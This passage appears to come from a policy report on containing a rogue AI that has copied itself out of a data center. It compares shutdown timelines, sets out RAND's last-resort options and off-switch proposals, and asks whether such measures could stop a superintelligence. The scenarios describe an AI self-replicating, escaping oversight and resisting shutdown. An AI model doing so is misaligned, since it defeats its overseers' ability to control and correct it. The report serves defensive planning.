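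Containing an AI does not remove it, so the breakout may resume if officials reconnect the machines while a copy survives. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. Replacing the affected hardware would be safer but very expensive. Operators also need backups made before the escape and kept offline, since later ones might be compromised.

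### How many hours a decision can take

Suppose an AI copies itself from a company's data center to a rented machine, and an alarm goes off immediately. The table compares an American response under today's arrangements with one that the government has prepared and rehearsed. All the times are assumptions.

| Step | Who acts | Today | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | The company's duty officer | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
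| Find the outside machines | The company and the federal cybersecurity agency | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Decide on a shutdown | Today, the attorney general; if prepared, the secretary of commerce | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Get a court order | A federal judge | 12 hours | None; the court reviews the decision afterward |
| Turn off the machines | Data center operators | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | | 48 hours | 4 hours |

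Suppose also that the number of sites running the system doubles every *D* hours, and that authorities can close at most 20 sites at once. After *t* hours, the system is running at 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup> sites.

| Sites double every | Sites after 4 hours | Sites after 48 hours | Time until there are 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 4 | 104 hours |
| 6 hours | 2 | 256 | 26 hours |
| 2 hours | 4 | As many as it can find suitable machines for | 9 hours |

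Sending a terabyte of weights over a fast 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, so the time the system needs to double its number of copies would depend mostly on how quickly it could get machines. Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute would therefore give officials more time.

Under these assumptions, today's arrangements work only against the slowest system, while the prepared response works against all three. But both results depend on an immediate alarm. OpenAI took twelve days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A system that doubled once a day would have about 4,000 sites after twelve days, and even a four-hour response would then come far too late.

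A four-hour response also leaves less time to rule out a false alarm. The first measures should therefore be easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a building, and the government should compensate the owners if the alarm was false.

### RAND's options of last resort

If the system had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, with effects worldwide. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center.

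| Option | Damage to people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Widespread loss of power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation | Nobody knows how much equipment it would disable |
| Shutting down the internet | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and the military | No central switch, and too many alternative connections |
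| Releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one | Possibly a second system out of control | Nobody has built or tested one for this purpose |

The pulse would be strong enough only over a fairly small area below each explosion. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would also protect much of the equipment inside them. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

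An internet shutdown would need the cooperation of many companies and countries. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the busiest exchanges and cables would disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

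Vermeer considers the third option more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative. One version would spread simple programs that use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could, but people might be unable to control an AI with enough freedom to win. Gruetzemacher would save such tools for removing copies after containment, because they do not immediately cut off anything the rogue AI depends on.

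Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore the top priority. These findings provide little information about an AI that is still in a few known buildings, where local measures are much more likely to work.

### The off switch and other preparations

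*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), proposes that governments build an "off switch" for AI. The switch would consist of the equipment, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could have several levels, so that officials could stop just one kind of activity, or stop it only briefly.

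Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt to AI development, but they mainly ask people to preserve the option. In their three-stage halt, officials would first deal with any immediate danger, then pause development for months or years, and use that time to set up a longer moratorium. A first version of the off switch might work only in the United States.

They have no detailed design yet. The open questions in their research agenda include who should control the switch, what the chain of command would be, and how many false alarms are acceptable in return for missing fewer real emergencies. Another is how to keep someone from using the switch to seize power, or an AI from using it to shut down other systems. They think a treaty that bound every member equally would be safest, but its members would still have to agree on when to act.

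Some of the necessary tools are ready. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers or monitoring them continuously. But chips that report their own location, and ways to monitor personal computers, have no working prototypes. A government could therefore start by listing large data centers and the people who can turn each one off, day or night.

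Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Besides limiting each system's access, their playbook recommends these preparations:

- Work out in detail how each system could cause harm, and test it for those dangers before deployment.
- Set rules for where people may use AI.
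- Have both people and other AIs monitor it closely.
- Write emergency plans that cover many kinds of incident and are easy to put into effect.

The risk changes whenever a system gains new abilities or access. For example, a hospital that uses an AI to schedule staff needs to assess the risk again if it also lets the AI order drugs. Stix and colleagues list these measures but don't work out how to implement them. China already has a general structure for such planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes an emergency law that covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery, and a national AI safety framework whose principles now include preventing loss of control.

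### Whether any of this could stop a superintelligence

People might not have to outwit a superintelligence to contain it. Gruetzemacher, drawing on other RAND research, argues that even a superintelligence cannot break physical and mathematical laws, so engineers should build safeguards that rely on them. Robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorization. Power stations could have manual switches that no software can override. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people. Each attempt would give people a chance to notice, and an AI that expected to fail might not try.

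This is most convincing soon after an escape, when the system still depends on a few large computing sites. But the safeguards have to be in place almost everywhere beforehand, and one forgotten weakness could defeat them. Gruetzemacher wants an exhaustive list of the conditions that would keep recovery possible, but does not know what organization could manage it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Deterrence could also backfire, since a system that expects people to replace it soon may take greater risks.

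A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that if people could stop any superintelligence that tried to do harm, they would also be protected from one that obeyed a criminal or a hostile state. This added protection is a strong reason to do the research, but it does not make the research more likely to succeed.

Emergency measures are therefore a reasonable defense against systems somewhat more capable than today's, running on machines that people can find. Against a superintelligence, they might work in the first few hours, but nobody should count on them after that. Suppose people want to keep the chance of an escape that isn't stopped below 1%. If emergency measures stop nine escapes in ten, the chance of an escape can be almost 10%. If they stop only one in ten, it must be below about 1.1%, so prevention must fail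 about one-ninth as often.

An off switch is also much more likely to work if officials use it before a superintelligence exists, while the systems in the data centers cannot yet resist. A developer asking for permission to train a more capable model should not be able to cite a national emergency plan to make up for weak safeguards.
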